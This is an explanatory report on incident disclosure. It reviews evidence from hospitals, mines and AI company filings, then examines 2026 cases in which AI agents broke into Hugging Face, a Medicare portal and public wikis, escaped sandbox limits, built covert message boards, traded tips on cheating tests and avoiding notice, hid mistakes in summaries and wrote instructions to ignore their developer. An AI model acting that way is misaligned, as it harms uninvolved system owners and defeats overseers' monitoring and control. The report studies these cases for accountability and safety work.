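In *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs*, Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) compared trends at four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted such a programme with trends at similar hospitals that didn't, a comparison that earlier research lacked. Some of the four had better trends in new claims and legal defence costs, other outcomes didn't change significantly, and none of the hospitals did worse. This result is much more modest than Michigan's, and I suspect it is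 closer to what an ordinary hospital should expect.

Even this result is disputed. In *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (2023), LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz alleged three serious statistical flaws in the original analysis. The original researchers rejected the criticisms and said the critics' alternative method gave inaccurate results. In *A Rejoinder on the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program* (2023), the critics objected that the original analysis ignored sudden jumps right after a programme begins.

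Their objection matters because the trend in claims can improve while the number of claims stays higher than before. For example, a hospital might receive a steady 10 claims a month. If claims jump to 16 a month when it starts telling patients about errors, and then fall by 0.2 every month, the hospital will still receive 12 a month after 20 months of improvement. Outsiders can't settle the dispute by checking whether this happened in Massachusetts, because the researchers' data agreement doesn't let others examine the data.

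Hospitals can probably tell patients about errors and offer compensation without a surge in costs. Data on claims and costs can't show whether doing so makes care safer.

### Publishing what was already public

American mine operators gave researchers a cleaner comparison. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A few months later Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. It requires mining companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, to list each mine's serious violations, proposed fines and deaths in their financial reports. If inspectors issue an order because of an imminent danger, the company must announce it within four business days.

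*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett, 2017) examines a rule that required SEC-registered companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The government's mine inspectorate already published these records on its website, so the rule only made them more prominent. After it took effect, safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at these companies' mines, relative to mines whose owners didn't have to file such reports. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the companies shifted some time from production to safety.

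The comparison group controls for anything that affected all mines equally, such as tighter inspections after the explosion, but not for anything that affected only the listed companies. The mine that exploded belonged to a listed company, so journalists and inspectors may have paid more attention to other listed owners too.

Companies might also have responded by hiding injuries, but this is unlikely to explain the whole improvement because reported injuries and citations fell by similar amounts. The mines supply the injury figures, while the citations come from government inspectors who visit without warning, which makes them the kind of second measure that Edmondson's hospitals needed.

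Although the records were already public, publishing them in company filings mattered because few people had been reading them. To assess a company, an investor would have had to find out which mines it owned, look up each one and add up the results. Once the figures appeared in a document they already read, investors could react to them, and the study found signs that they did. Executives may have reacted too, since a chief executive who had never opened the inspectorate's website now had to sign a report containing the numbers. In terms of the unravelling argument, the rule made existing information harder for the audience to overlook.

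An organisation that says its incidents are "available on request", or lists them on a page that nobody visits, has technically made them visible, but the evidence from mines suggests it would benefit more from putting the totals in a document that its members, donors or customers already read. The mining reports give counts for each mine and need not name any miner, so they also avoid most of the privacy problem.

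### What busy internal hotlines indicate

Reports made inside a company rarely reach the public. Since 2002 American law has required listed companies to give employees a confidential, anonymous way to report accounting problems to the board's audit committee. Many companies hire an outside firm to run a hotline that also takes complaints about harassment, safety and other matters.

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained records of more than a million internal whistleblowing reports from a large hotline provider. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), they found that companies whose employees used the hotline more later had fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. A company one standard deviation higher in hotline use had about 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20% less in settlements.

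These results suggest that rising complaints are, on average, a good sign for a company, though a director might reasonably worry about them. This may be because managers who hear about a problem early can fix it before it reaches a court, and because employees who trust the company to act are less likely to go to a regulator.

The second reason is less reassuring, because an employee who reports fraud to the hotline and receives a polite answer might let the matter drop, which would reduce lawsuits without reducing fraud. The study also can't prove that the hotlines caused the improvement, since companies with honest managers probably have both busier hotlines and fewer crimes. All the companies bought their hotlines from the same provider, so the results may not hold for companies without a hotline.

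Even so, boards should worry more than they usually do when a hotline receives very few reports. Like the empty suggestion boxes at the mobile-phone plant, this may mean that staff think reporting is useless or dangerous. To help find out, the board could survey staff anonymously on whether they know how to report a problem and whether they would dare to.

### AI incidents in company filings

American mining companies must include a count of their incidents in financial reports, but no American rule requires this of AI companies. A listed company must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and it makes the first judgement about which risks qualify.

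*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined what companies disclose under this rule. The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. An AI model sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, and agreed closely with a human checker on samples of 100. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had a company's filings from before and after the incident, so they could check whether the company had warned of that type of risk.

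| When the company's filings mentioned the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

This is a generous test, because a company passes if it warns that its AI might give false information, even if it never mentions the incident in which the AI did so. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases, or 1.7%.

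Companies were far more likely to warn about harms that might cost them money. Their filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as crashes and errors, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the first type of risk but not the second.

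A company's size also affects whether its filings warn of a risk. Amazon's filings had warned of the relevant risk in only 8 of 150 incidents. Even a serious injury to one warehouse worker is unlikely to affect the value of a company that large.

The share of AI incidents whose type never appeared in company filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that filings have become more informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies' cybersecurity warnings used to be associated with later breaches. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began warning about cyberattacks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the association weakened. Something similar may be happening with AI. When an incident matched an existing warning, companies left the wording unchanged in 45% of cases and made only unspecific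 changes in another 44%. Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that this risk had already led to an incident.

Broad warnings can also benefit the company. Another study they cite found that share prices react less to an incident when the company has already disclosed that kind of risk. This gives lawyers a reason to list every risk they can think of, even though readers then learn almost nothing from any one of them.

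In a separate study, *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 incidents from one public database to 21 listed American companies and searched each company's filings from the following 12 months. They fixed their main methods in advance. The companies specifically disclosed four incidents (1.3%) and, for three more, mentioned only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit. In 278 cases, the company used general language about the same kind of technology or harm, but only 84 of those passages matched both the technology and the harm.

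The few incidents that companies disclosed tended to involve large costs or legal cases. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million connected with its Cruise robotaxis. To check whether their searches had missed anything, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents and found no further disclosures. They had too few disclosed incidents to tell whether companies report severe harms more often than minor ones.

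Neither study shows that companies broke the law, which requires them to disclose only what matters to investors. The companies also didn't hide the existence of these incidents from the public, since the databases rely largely on press coverage. That reliance means the studies can't measure more serious secrecy, where a company tells no one about an incident. If OpenAI had never told anyone about the Medicare breach, it would be missing from both the databases and any filing, and would not have counted as a failure to disclose.

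Securities filings also leave out much of the AI industry. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI, which was not registered, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

The mining rule seems to have worked better because it left companies less to decide. Congress specified which numbers to publish, government inspectors produced many of them, and companies had to publish them whether or not they thought investors would care. A rule for AI incidents could copy this, but it would first need a definition of "incident" clear enough for incidents to be counted, and nobody currently inspects AI companies as the government inspects mines.

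### Whom confidentiality protected, and who could check

The arrangements differ in what they kept confidential and in who outside the organisation could act if it failed to do its part.

| Arrangement | Kept confidential | Who learned what | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation reporting | The reporter's name | The industry and the public learned of hazards | NASA, with the FAA honouring the waiver |
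| Danish and EU aviation reporting | The reporter's name | National authorities received reports, and the public received summaries | Aviation authorities, and in the EU a body for staff complaints |
| Michigan's hospitals | Usually the doctor's name in the national data bank | Patients learned of errors | The courts |
| Mine-safety filings | Miners' names | Investors and the public saw the totals | The mine inspectorate and the SEC |
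| Company hotlines | The reporter's name, if requested, and usually the complaint | Compliance staff and sometimes the board | Courts and regulators, if the complaint reached them |
| AI risks in filings | Nearly all particulars of incidents | Investors read general warnings | The SEC, for risks that matter to investors |

Confidentiality worked best when it protected people who described events that might otherwise have stayed unknown, while publishing worked best for an organisation's totals, particularly if someone outside the organisation had counted them. An airline or hospital can do both by promising pilots or nurses confidentiality and publishing how many reports it received and what it changed.

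Each of these arrangements relied on an outside body, though in different ways. NASA made a promise of confidentiality believable because it had no power to punish and didn't answer to any airline. Mine inspectors made the published numbers believable because the companies couldn't edit them. Michigan's patients could go to court if they thought an offer was unfair, which probably led the hospitals to make better offers. An organisation that copies only the internal part of one of these arrangements, such as the reporting form or the apology, shouldn't expect the same results.

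Most of the reports were also about mistakes by ordinary staff or faults in equipment. A pilot who reports that he misread an altimeter isn't accusing anyone else, and his airline has good reason to welcome the report. The records contain much less about what happens when an employee reports that the chief executive ordered something unsafe. Hotlines do receive complaints about senior people, but Stubben and Welch counted how much employees used the hotlines. A high count doesn't show that a complaint about the chief executive reached someone who could overrule him.

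## AI companies' incidents in 2026: what was said and when

American companies rarely mention specific AI incidents to their investors. But in the summer of 2026, several AI developers had to discuss some in public, and the dates they and others gave make it possible to compare what each party knew with what it said. The cases with the best-documented dates are three in which OpenAI's agents misused other people's systems.

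| | Hugging Face | German wiki | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 24 May to 2 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI finds out | 20 July | By August, perhaps by early July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells those affected | 20 July | Not before the press reports of early September | 10 September |
| The public finds out | 16 July | 4 September | 24 September |
| Who tells the public first | Hugging Face | Outside researchers and Reuters | Australia's prime minister |

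OpenAI was not the first to tell the public in any of the three cases. It contacted Hugging Face on the day it realised its agents were probably responsible, and published a statement a day later. But it waited 29 days to tell Services Australia, and the man who hosts the German wiki said in September that he had heard nothing from OpenAI. The company acted fastest when the victim had already gone public, perhaps because it had little to gain from waiting once people were looking for the culprit. But it also considered the Hugging Face attack unprecedented and needed Hugging Face's records to understand it, so three cases aren't enough to establish why it acted faster.

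### The first statements about Hugging Face

Hugging Face told its users about an attack on 16 July, within days of stopping it. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explained that an autonomous system of AI agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data, and didn't know which AI model had powered it. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

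This was a good first notice for an unfinished investigation, but it didn't include a date for the next report or a more exact time for the attack than "earlier this week".

On 17 July, OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were involved, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity inside its network. While investigating the alert on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), staff learned that the agents were involved in the attack when they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and found that it had already done so because of the attack.

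In its public statement the next day, OpenAI (2026) accepted that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. It also said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the alert on 19 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, that alert concerned later activity against OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. A reader of the July statement could easily have concluded that OpenAI caught its agents attacking another company. Reuters' sources, cited in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026), said OpenAI had no idea what had happened until after the attack was over.

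### Which omissions had a good reason

The statement left out a great deal, and people in the industry soon asked for more. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, collected several requests on 24 July. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the attack. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know how the model had rationalised its actions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists that the company was still investigating. A spokesperson promised a technical report but gave no date. A day later Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence.

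OpenAI supplied the missing information in stages.

| Missing on 21 July | When OpenAI supplied it | Was there a good reason to wait? |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the outside software with the unknown flaw | 28 July | Yes, while its maker worked on a fix |
| The agents' use of accounts on other services | 28 July | Yes, while OpenAI identified the owners and told them |
| How the agents cooperated | 5 August | Yes, because staff first had to study the logs |
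| The dates of the attack | By 5 August | Hardly |
| Earlier warnings inside OpenAI | 26 August | Only for the explanation of why staff didn't act on them |

Hugging Face's analysis alone covered more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, so a full explanation from OpenAI after three days would have been guesswork. The transcript Schulman wanted might also have contained working attack methods, which gave OpenAI a fair case for editing it before release.

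In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI called one of the two models involved a "pre-release model", which suggested that customers would soon be using it. A week later it corrected this, explaining that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The correction seems to have done little harm, because OpenAI had labelled its findings preliminary. Fear of getting a detail wrong is therefore a weak reason to delay a first notice, at least when the company says which parts it is unsure of.

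By 24 July neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Withholding the date is harder to excuse, because users checking their accounts for intruders needed to know which days to look at, and the date would not help a future attacker.

Hugging Face published a fuller account first, in a 23-page report in late July, when OpenAI added only seven bullet points to its own statement (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's 37-page technical report, published four weeks later, revealed that the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and broken deep into OpenAI's own research systems. The report also listed warnings from before the attack, which was the most damaging part for OpenAI.

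### Warnings that did not reach the right people

Agents had been finding ways around OpenAI's restrictions since May. They left messages for each other on an internal server meant to supply them with software, and some used it to reach the internet. Staff saw signs of this several times.

1. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
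2. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test in which agents were using the message board. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
3. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the server, responders found that somebody had gained an administrator's control of it. They took it offline, removed the agents' credentials and closed the known gaps. On 6 July OpenAI told the software's maker about a flaw, and on 7 July the tests resumed.
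4. By 8 July agents were on the internet again and had built a new message board. The attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July incident were unaware of the message board and of what the agents' communication meant. Yet two groups of its staff had already seen the board, one in May and the other in June. The breakdown in communication between colleagues therefore came before any omission from OpenAI's public statements.

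This could have happened without anyone hiding anything. On-call engineers see many strange alerts, most of them harmless, and agents leaving notes on a server may have seemed merely odd. If every responder could have searched one log of incidents and near misses, the July team would have had a good chance of finding the earlier sightings before restarting the tests. Making incidents visible by default is useful here even if no outsider ever reads the log.

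OpenAI's investigation justified withholding the on-call staff's names and delaying an explanation of their advice, but it didn't justify leaving out that agents had taken over an internal server two weeks before the public statement. The security team had opened an incident about the takeover at the time, so confirming it didn't require weeks of analysis. The sightings in May and June may have taken longer to find, and outsiders can't tell when OpenAI's investigators learned of them.

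The warnings were material because they changed what other organisations could learn. Another developer would have learned from the July statement that capable models can find unknown flaws in software, which is alarming but hard to act on quickly. It could learn a specific precaution from the August report, which was to stop a test when agents start leaving messages for each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also focused mainly on the missed warnings. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

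The company still supplied nearly all this evidence against itself. It could have published a report that began on 8 July, and few outsiders would have known what was missing. The two research groups it invited to examine the agents' behaviour could not have supplied the missing part, because the period they studied didn't include May.

### The German wiki

The agents that took over the German wiki behaved similarly, but on a public website. DseWiki is a largely dormant site for programmers that anyone can edit. According to Willison's timeline, agents began posting there on 24 May, and on 2 June a human moderator noticed what looked like spam and started deleting it. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. The agents responded to the deletions by making backup pages. Their activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

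Outside researchers counted more than 15,000 edits on the wiki, while The Next Web puts the number of posts at roughly 18,000. In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) refers to nearly 20,000 messages on public websites, which may include sites other than the wiki. The agents were mostly swapping tips on how to cheat in OpenAI's tests and avoid notice. The moderator deleted pages one by one every evening for six weeks, tens of hours of apparently unpaid work according to Business Today (2026).

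Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, who both search for unauthorised agent activity, found the pages in late August. Seetharaman and Satter reported the discovery for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The reporters' sources said OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept the matter quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people also said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more widely at this kind of behaviour but met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers.

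OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It first said that it could not respond to research it hadn't been allowed to read, which was reasonable. The next day it acknowledged the episode and promised a framework for disclosing similar ones. But *OpenAI acknowledges agents' misuse of German wiki* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company did not immediately answer when Reuters asked what it had known and why it had waited.

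Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, says that unnamed employees described pressure from executives to keep quiet. The OpenAI statement she reports denied pressure from lawyers, so the denial is narrower than the accusation. Outsiders can't settle the dispute about the lawyers, because the sources are anonymous and the company has an interest in denying the story.

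#### When OpenAI noticed

The researchers suspect that somebody at OpenAI knew much earlier than August. Nolan reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from web addresses linked to OpenAI, and that the researchers inferred that staff had found the agents and shut them down. The last edits date from 2 July, so if the researchers are right, some employees knew before the attack on Hugging Face began. However, the activity may have stopped because a training run ended.

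Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, stresses that two people searching the open web, rather than a monitoring system, exposed the episode. OpenAI needed better monitoring if it missed thousands of public messages for weeks, or a rule about whom to tell if employees saw them in June and didn't pass the news on. OpenAI could settle which of these happened by publishing when anyone there first looked at the wiki and what that person did next.

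#### What the label decided

OpenAI handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident but treated the wiki episode as misalignment. According to The Next Web, the distinction is real because the attack had security consequences for another company, while the wiki episode looked like a research finding to OpenAI.

The two labels lead to different routines, though. A security team that finds its company has broken into someone else's system normally tells the owner, while a research team that finds odd behaviour normally studies it and publishes when it has something to say. OpenAI treated the wiki as research, which left no obvious person responsible for contacting the moderator. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that the company had not been in touch. OpenAI did not directly answer when asked whether it was contacting the sites' owners.

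The failure to tell Leitner may reflect a badly chosen category more than a cover-up, but the remedy takes little effort either way. Whenever an agent misbehaves, a company can check whether it touched anything belonging to someone else and, if so, tell that person, whatever the company calls the event internally.

OpenAI complained that nobody had agreed on a standard for reporting misalignment. That might explain why the company didn't volunteer the episode, but it doesn't explain silence in response to a direct question. Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman from New York, said that he and a colleague had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. Nolan reports that the European Commission did receive an incident report about the wiki, though the Commission wouldn't say when.

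### What OpenAI knew about Medicare while answering other questions

The Medicare portal breach also affects how to read OpenAI's other statements that summer. On 28 July the company said that, based on its review to date, it had found no other activity as severe or extensive as the attack on Hugging Face. Nothing suggests this was false at the time, but 15 days later the company's security team had a written record of the Medicare breach.

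OpenAI might have judged the Australian breach less severe than the compromise of a whole platform, which is what the July assurance referred to. But the assurance stayed on its website after the review behind it had found a break-in at a government agency, and readers had no way of knowing about that finding. A company that tells the public it has found nothing else should say when it will confirm or withdraw the statement.

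On 10 August Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led dozens of members of the US Congress in asking OpenAI for information about its security lapses. OpenAI replied on 31 August. In a second letter two days later, Casar (2026) complained that the reply acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but declined to describe or count them. OpenAI had also not yet told him how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised boundary, or how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone.

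The Medicare breach took place in June, though the footnote may refer to other events. OpenAI had recorded the breach 19 days before it wrote its reply, and Services Australia still hadn't heard about it. Not wanting the agency to learn of the breach from an American congressman would have been a good reason to call the agency first and answer Congress the next day, but it doesn't justify the ten more days that passed before OpenAI sent its e-mail.

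### Anthropic, Meta, Google and a government laboratory

OpenAI's statement of 21 July was the first of several. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed its own cases on 30 July. They involved three outside organisations and dated back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported at the time. Anthropic later added a fourth case. Meta followed on 5 August. In September, Google confirmed an incident after a press report about a test in May.

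*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) summarises Anthropic's four cases. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did, and they reached real systems. In one case a model published a malicious software package, and 15 computers installed it. The owners of those computers had nothing to do with the exercise, so they are affected parties as much as Hugging Face was.

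The timing of these announcements has two plausible explanations. Anthropic and Meta may have searched their own records after reading about Hugging Face, in which case OpenAI's disclosure helped uncover incidents elsewhere. Or they may have already known about their incidents and found it easier to disclose them once a competitor had taken the worst of the criticism. To tell which is right, readers need to know when each company discovered its incident and when it published. OpenAI's August report is more useful than most corporate statements because it gives both dates, and the comparison is often unflattering to OpenAI.

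Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave Congress a total. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) says Anthropic's reply also failed to address how often an internally deployed model had acted outside its container in the past year, and whether the company had told any government body, affected party or the public. Both companies may have lacked a reliable count, but saying so would have told Congress something about their monitoring.

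Lemieux and Abouzeid report incidents in model tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute deliberately gave agents internet access, and agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In one run, an agent created fake identities to try to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, so that part was a near miss.

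Because the institute gave the number of runs, readers can calculate a rate of about 8%. That figure applies only to one set of demanding tests with internet access, and is weak evidence about ordinary use. It is still more informative than a list of cases without the total number of runs.

### Incidents that outsiders found first

After Reuters published its story about the wiki, other people began looking for similar pages. By 10 September, Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that includes Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, had traced probable agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds were small, and many had no independent confirmation.

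The volunteers could read what the agents had written but usually couldn't tell which company was running them. Some of the activity may not have come from the large developers, and some may not have come from AI agents. The group that exposed the German wiki added ten more sites to its report, and one of the researchers told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there".

Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an independent laboratory's finding that, as early as March, agents doing ordinary data-retrieval tasks had probed public data providers for weaknesses when normal retrieval failed. The agent in the Australian Medicare breach did much the same. The breach was therefore probably not an isolated event, and a developer that knew about the March behaviour would have had reason to check its agents' visits to other government data sites.

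OpenAI's technical report likewise moves the start of its agents' unauthorised use of Hugging Face back by two months. On 13 May an agent in a training run looked for a missing file using a credential that a Hugging Face user had accidentally left public. On 26 May other agents used six such credentials. OpenAI says the 26 May activity came from unrelated research and that it has no evidence connecting it with the July attack. Even if there is no technical connection, agents in separate pieces of work had started using strangers' credentials on the same website. That pattern is worth knowing about, but an investigation limited to a single attack will tend to leave it out.

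### How partial monitoring hides incidents from the developer

A developer's count of its incidents depends on what it monitors. At OpenAI, the 27 June alert came from a tool that detects suspicious network traffic, the 5 July alert followed an outage, and the 19 July alert came from unusual use of credentials. These tools look for intruders and faults. They can miss an agent that visits a website it shouldn't, because the visit resembles normal traffic.

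OpenAI had another kind of monitor that reads what an agent is doing and flags dangerous actions. It used this monitor in its products but not in the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Afterwards, OpenAI ran the monitor on some of the records and found that the monitor would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

OpenAI had removed some safeguards so that it could measure the models' full ability. A safeguard that makes a model refuse would spoil that measurement, but a monitor that only alerts a person wouldn't spoil it in the same way. OpenAI has since said it is putting much more computing power into this kind of monitoring.

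Searching old records recovers some of what monitoring missed, but the search has its own bias. OpenAI says it improved its search tools using hindsight about the behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. The improved tools should be good at finding similar cases, but may be no better than before at finding kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet described. Casar's letter refers to reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests, which OpenAI had not confirmed or denied in any document. If the reports are true, there may be few records from those periods to search.

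Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method could give a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from a developer's list. Suppose a developer finds 40 incidents, and outsiders searching separately find 15, of which 6 (40%) are already on the developer's list. If the developer found the same share of all incidents, the total would be about 100.

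The estimate will be too low if both searches mainly find the most obvious cases, and too high if outsiders look mostly in places the developer ignores. Nobody can currently calculate it, because most of the sites that volunteers found have no known link to a company. Developers could make the calculation possible by checking their logs for each site and publishing the results, including the sites they rule out.

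### Which incidents never enter the record

These cases exclude any incident that a developer successfully concealed, and the wiki shows how much outside discovery can depend on luck. The messages were on a public page, nobody had deleted all of them, and about half of the accounts had names that alluded to OpenAI. If the agents had used a private server and neutral names, Von Arx and Byrd would have found nothing.

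OpenAI has the longest list here, and its agents clearly did serious things. But it has also searched its old records on a very large scale and published dates that reflect badly on it, and after the wiki story broke, many volunteers looked specifically for its agents. Google's shorter list may reflect safer models, fewer risky tests, less searching or less disclosure.

Some incidents may already have been recorded incorrectly. When Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were. It found out because the agents' owner happened to be investigating at the same time and got in touch. A smaller victim might have noticed only a strange login, changed its passwords and recorded an attack by an unknown hacker.

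## Disclosure deadlines and reporting laws for AI developers

During the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI largely decided for itself whom to tell and when. After criticism of its silence about the German wiki, it wrote rules for future cases. California and the European Union already had reporting laws, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Outsiders can check an organisation's conduct against the deadlines and duties in such rules, though the rules alone don't show how it behaves.

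### OpenAI's voluntary framework

OpenAI published its framework for disclosing misalignment on 16 September 2026, 11 days after promising it. The company defines misalignment broadly enough to include behaviour that breaks a model's safety constraints as well as its instructions. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* says that OpenAI doesn't have to publish every unusual output. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* quotes the company as saying that useful cases are those that could help other developers anticipate a problem, reveal a weak safeguard or challenge assumptions about how models behave.

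Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the procedure.

1. Any employee may flag a suspected case.
2. Safety and alignment teams review it. They ask what happened, what is still unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to disclose it.
3. The case goes on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case that is "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. A larger investigation has no fixed timetable.
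4. An employee who wants a case disclosed but is overruled can take the disagreement to senior leadership.

Each report should cover what happened, whether it caused harm, how OpenAI discovered it and how far the investigation went. OpenAI also promises to include its own interpretation, the questions it can't yet answer and the steps it is taking. The open questions are especially useful because they show readers which conclusions might change.

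Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide disclosure standard existed and that the company hoped its own would inform shared standards and regulation. OpenAI also argues that outsiders need evidence they can examine before anyone decides how AI development should proceed. The most practical reason to disclose is that other developers' systems may soon reach similar capabilities. A warning helps those developers most if it arrives before their own agents do the same thing, which is a good argument for short deadlines. OpenAI may also have a self-interested reason, since the company that drafts the first standard has a head start in influencing the law.

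OpenAI says it will lean towards disclosure even when it is unsure how much an incident matters, and will publish before it has fixed the behaviour. As written, this policy comes close to making incidents visible by default.

### Who chooses the cases, and which have no deadline

OpenAI alone decides which cases to publish, and the framework assigns no outsider to check the cases the company rejects. Suppose staff flag 50 cases in three months. Reviewers publish 30 on time, put 10 on the slow track and reject 10. OpenAI could truthfully announce that it had met every deadline, although 20 cases were still private. It could also protect its record by moving any case running late to the slow track.

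The company could answer this objection with little effort by publishing how many cases staff flagged, how many went on each track and how many the reviewers rejected. It could also let an outsider read a random sample of the rejections. If one rejection in five were a mistake, a sample of ten would have about a 90% chance of including at least one mistake.

The slow track is a harder problem because it has no deadline, and its incidents are often ones in which somebody outside the company needs to act. It is meant for complex cases, particularly those involving third parties, and OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have gone there, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI has a fair reason for not fixing a date for its full findings, since its technical report on Hugging Face took more than five weeks.

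The first notice should still have a deadline. The framework allows an initial notice before an investigation ends but doesn't require one, and security, legal or responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details further. When OpenAI published the framework, it had known about the Medicare breach for at least five weeks, but it did not include the breach among the six cases it released that day. OpenAI may have been respecting Services Australia's wish for limited publicity, but it could have announced that an agent had broken into a government system in June and that the system's owner now knew, without naming the owner or the country.

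The appeal to senior leadership helps when an engineer and a safety reviewer disagree, but not when senior leaders are blocking disclosure, as unnamed employees alleged in the wiki case.

### The first reports

OpenAI released six cases with the framework. Financial Express lists when the company discovered each one, so readers can work out how long OpenAI took to publish it.

| What the models did | Discovered (2026) | Days until publication |
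|---|---|---|
| Shared files through public websites when the task allowed only local files | 16 April | 153 |
| Exchanged messages through an internal software repository | 25 May | 114 |
| Uploaded a file to the internet in order to cite it | 25 May | 114 |
| Used a stranger's exposed access key, then invented the figures it couldn't find | 25 May | 114 |
| Hid mistakes in the summaries they wrote during training | 9 July | 69 |
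| Wrote themselves instructions to ignore their developer | 9 August | 38 |

The summaries in the last two cases are notes a model writes during a long task so it can continue from them later. An instruction in the notes can therefore change what the model does next. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries in the August case.

The company had not promised to meet any deadlines when it discovered these cases, so it didn't break a promise. As a baseline, even the most recent case took about 27 business days, more than twice what the framework now allows after a minor investigation.

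The delay before a company discovers an incident can matter more than the delay in reporting it. Fried and Sabin report that models uploaded files to public hosting services in October and January, but OpenAI dates its discovery to 25 May. A deadline that starts at discovery does not cover the seven months that the October upload went unnoticed.

The software repository seems to be the improvised message board that an internal team saw in late May and whose significance other staff missed in July. If OpenAI had flagged it on 25 May and allowed 12 business days, the report would have been due on 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face began. Publishing the report might not have prevented the attack, but the safety and alignment teams would have had to examine the message board and write down what it meant. The staff who restarted the tests in July could then have read their conclusions.

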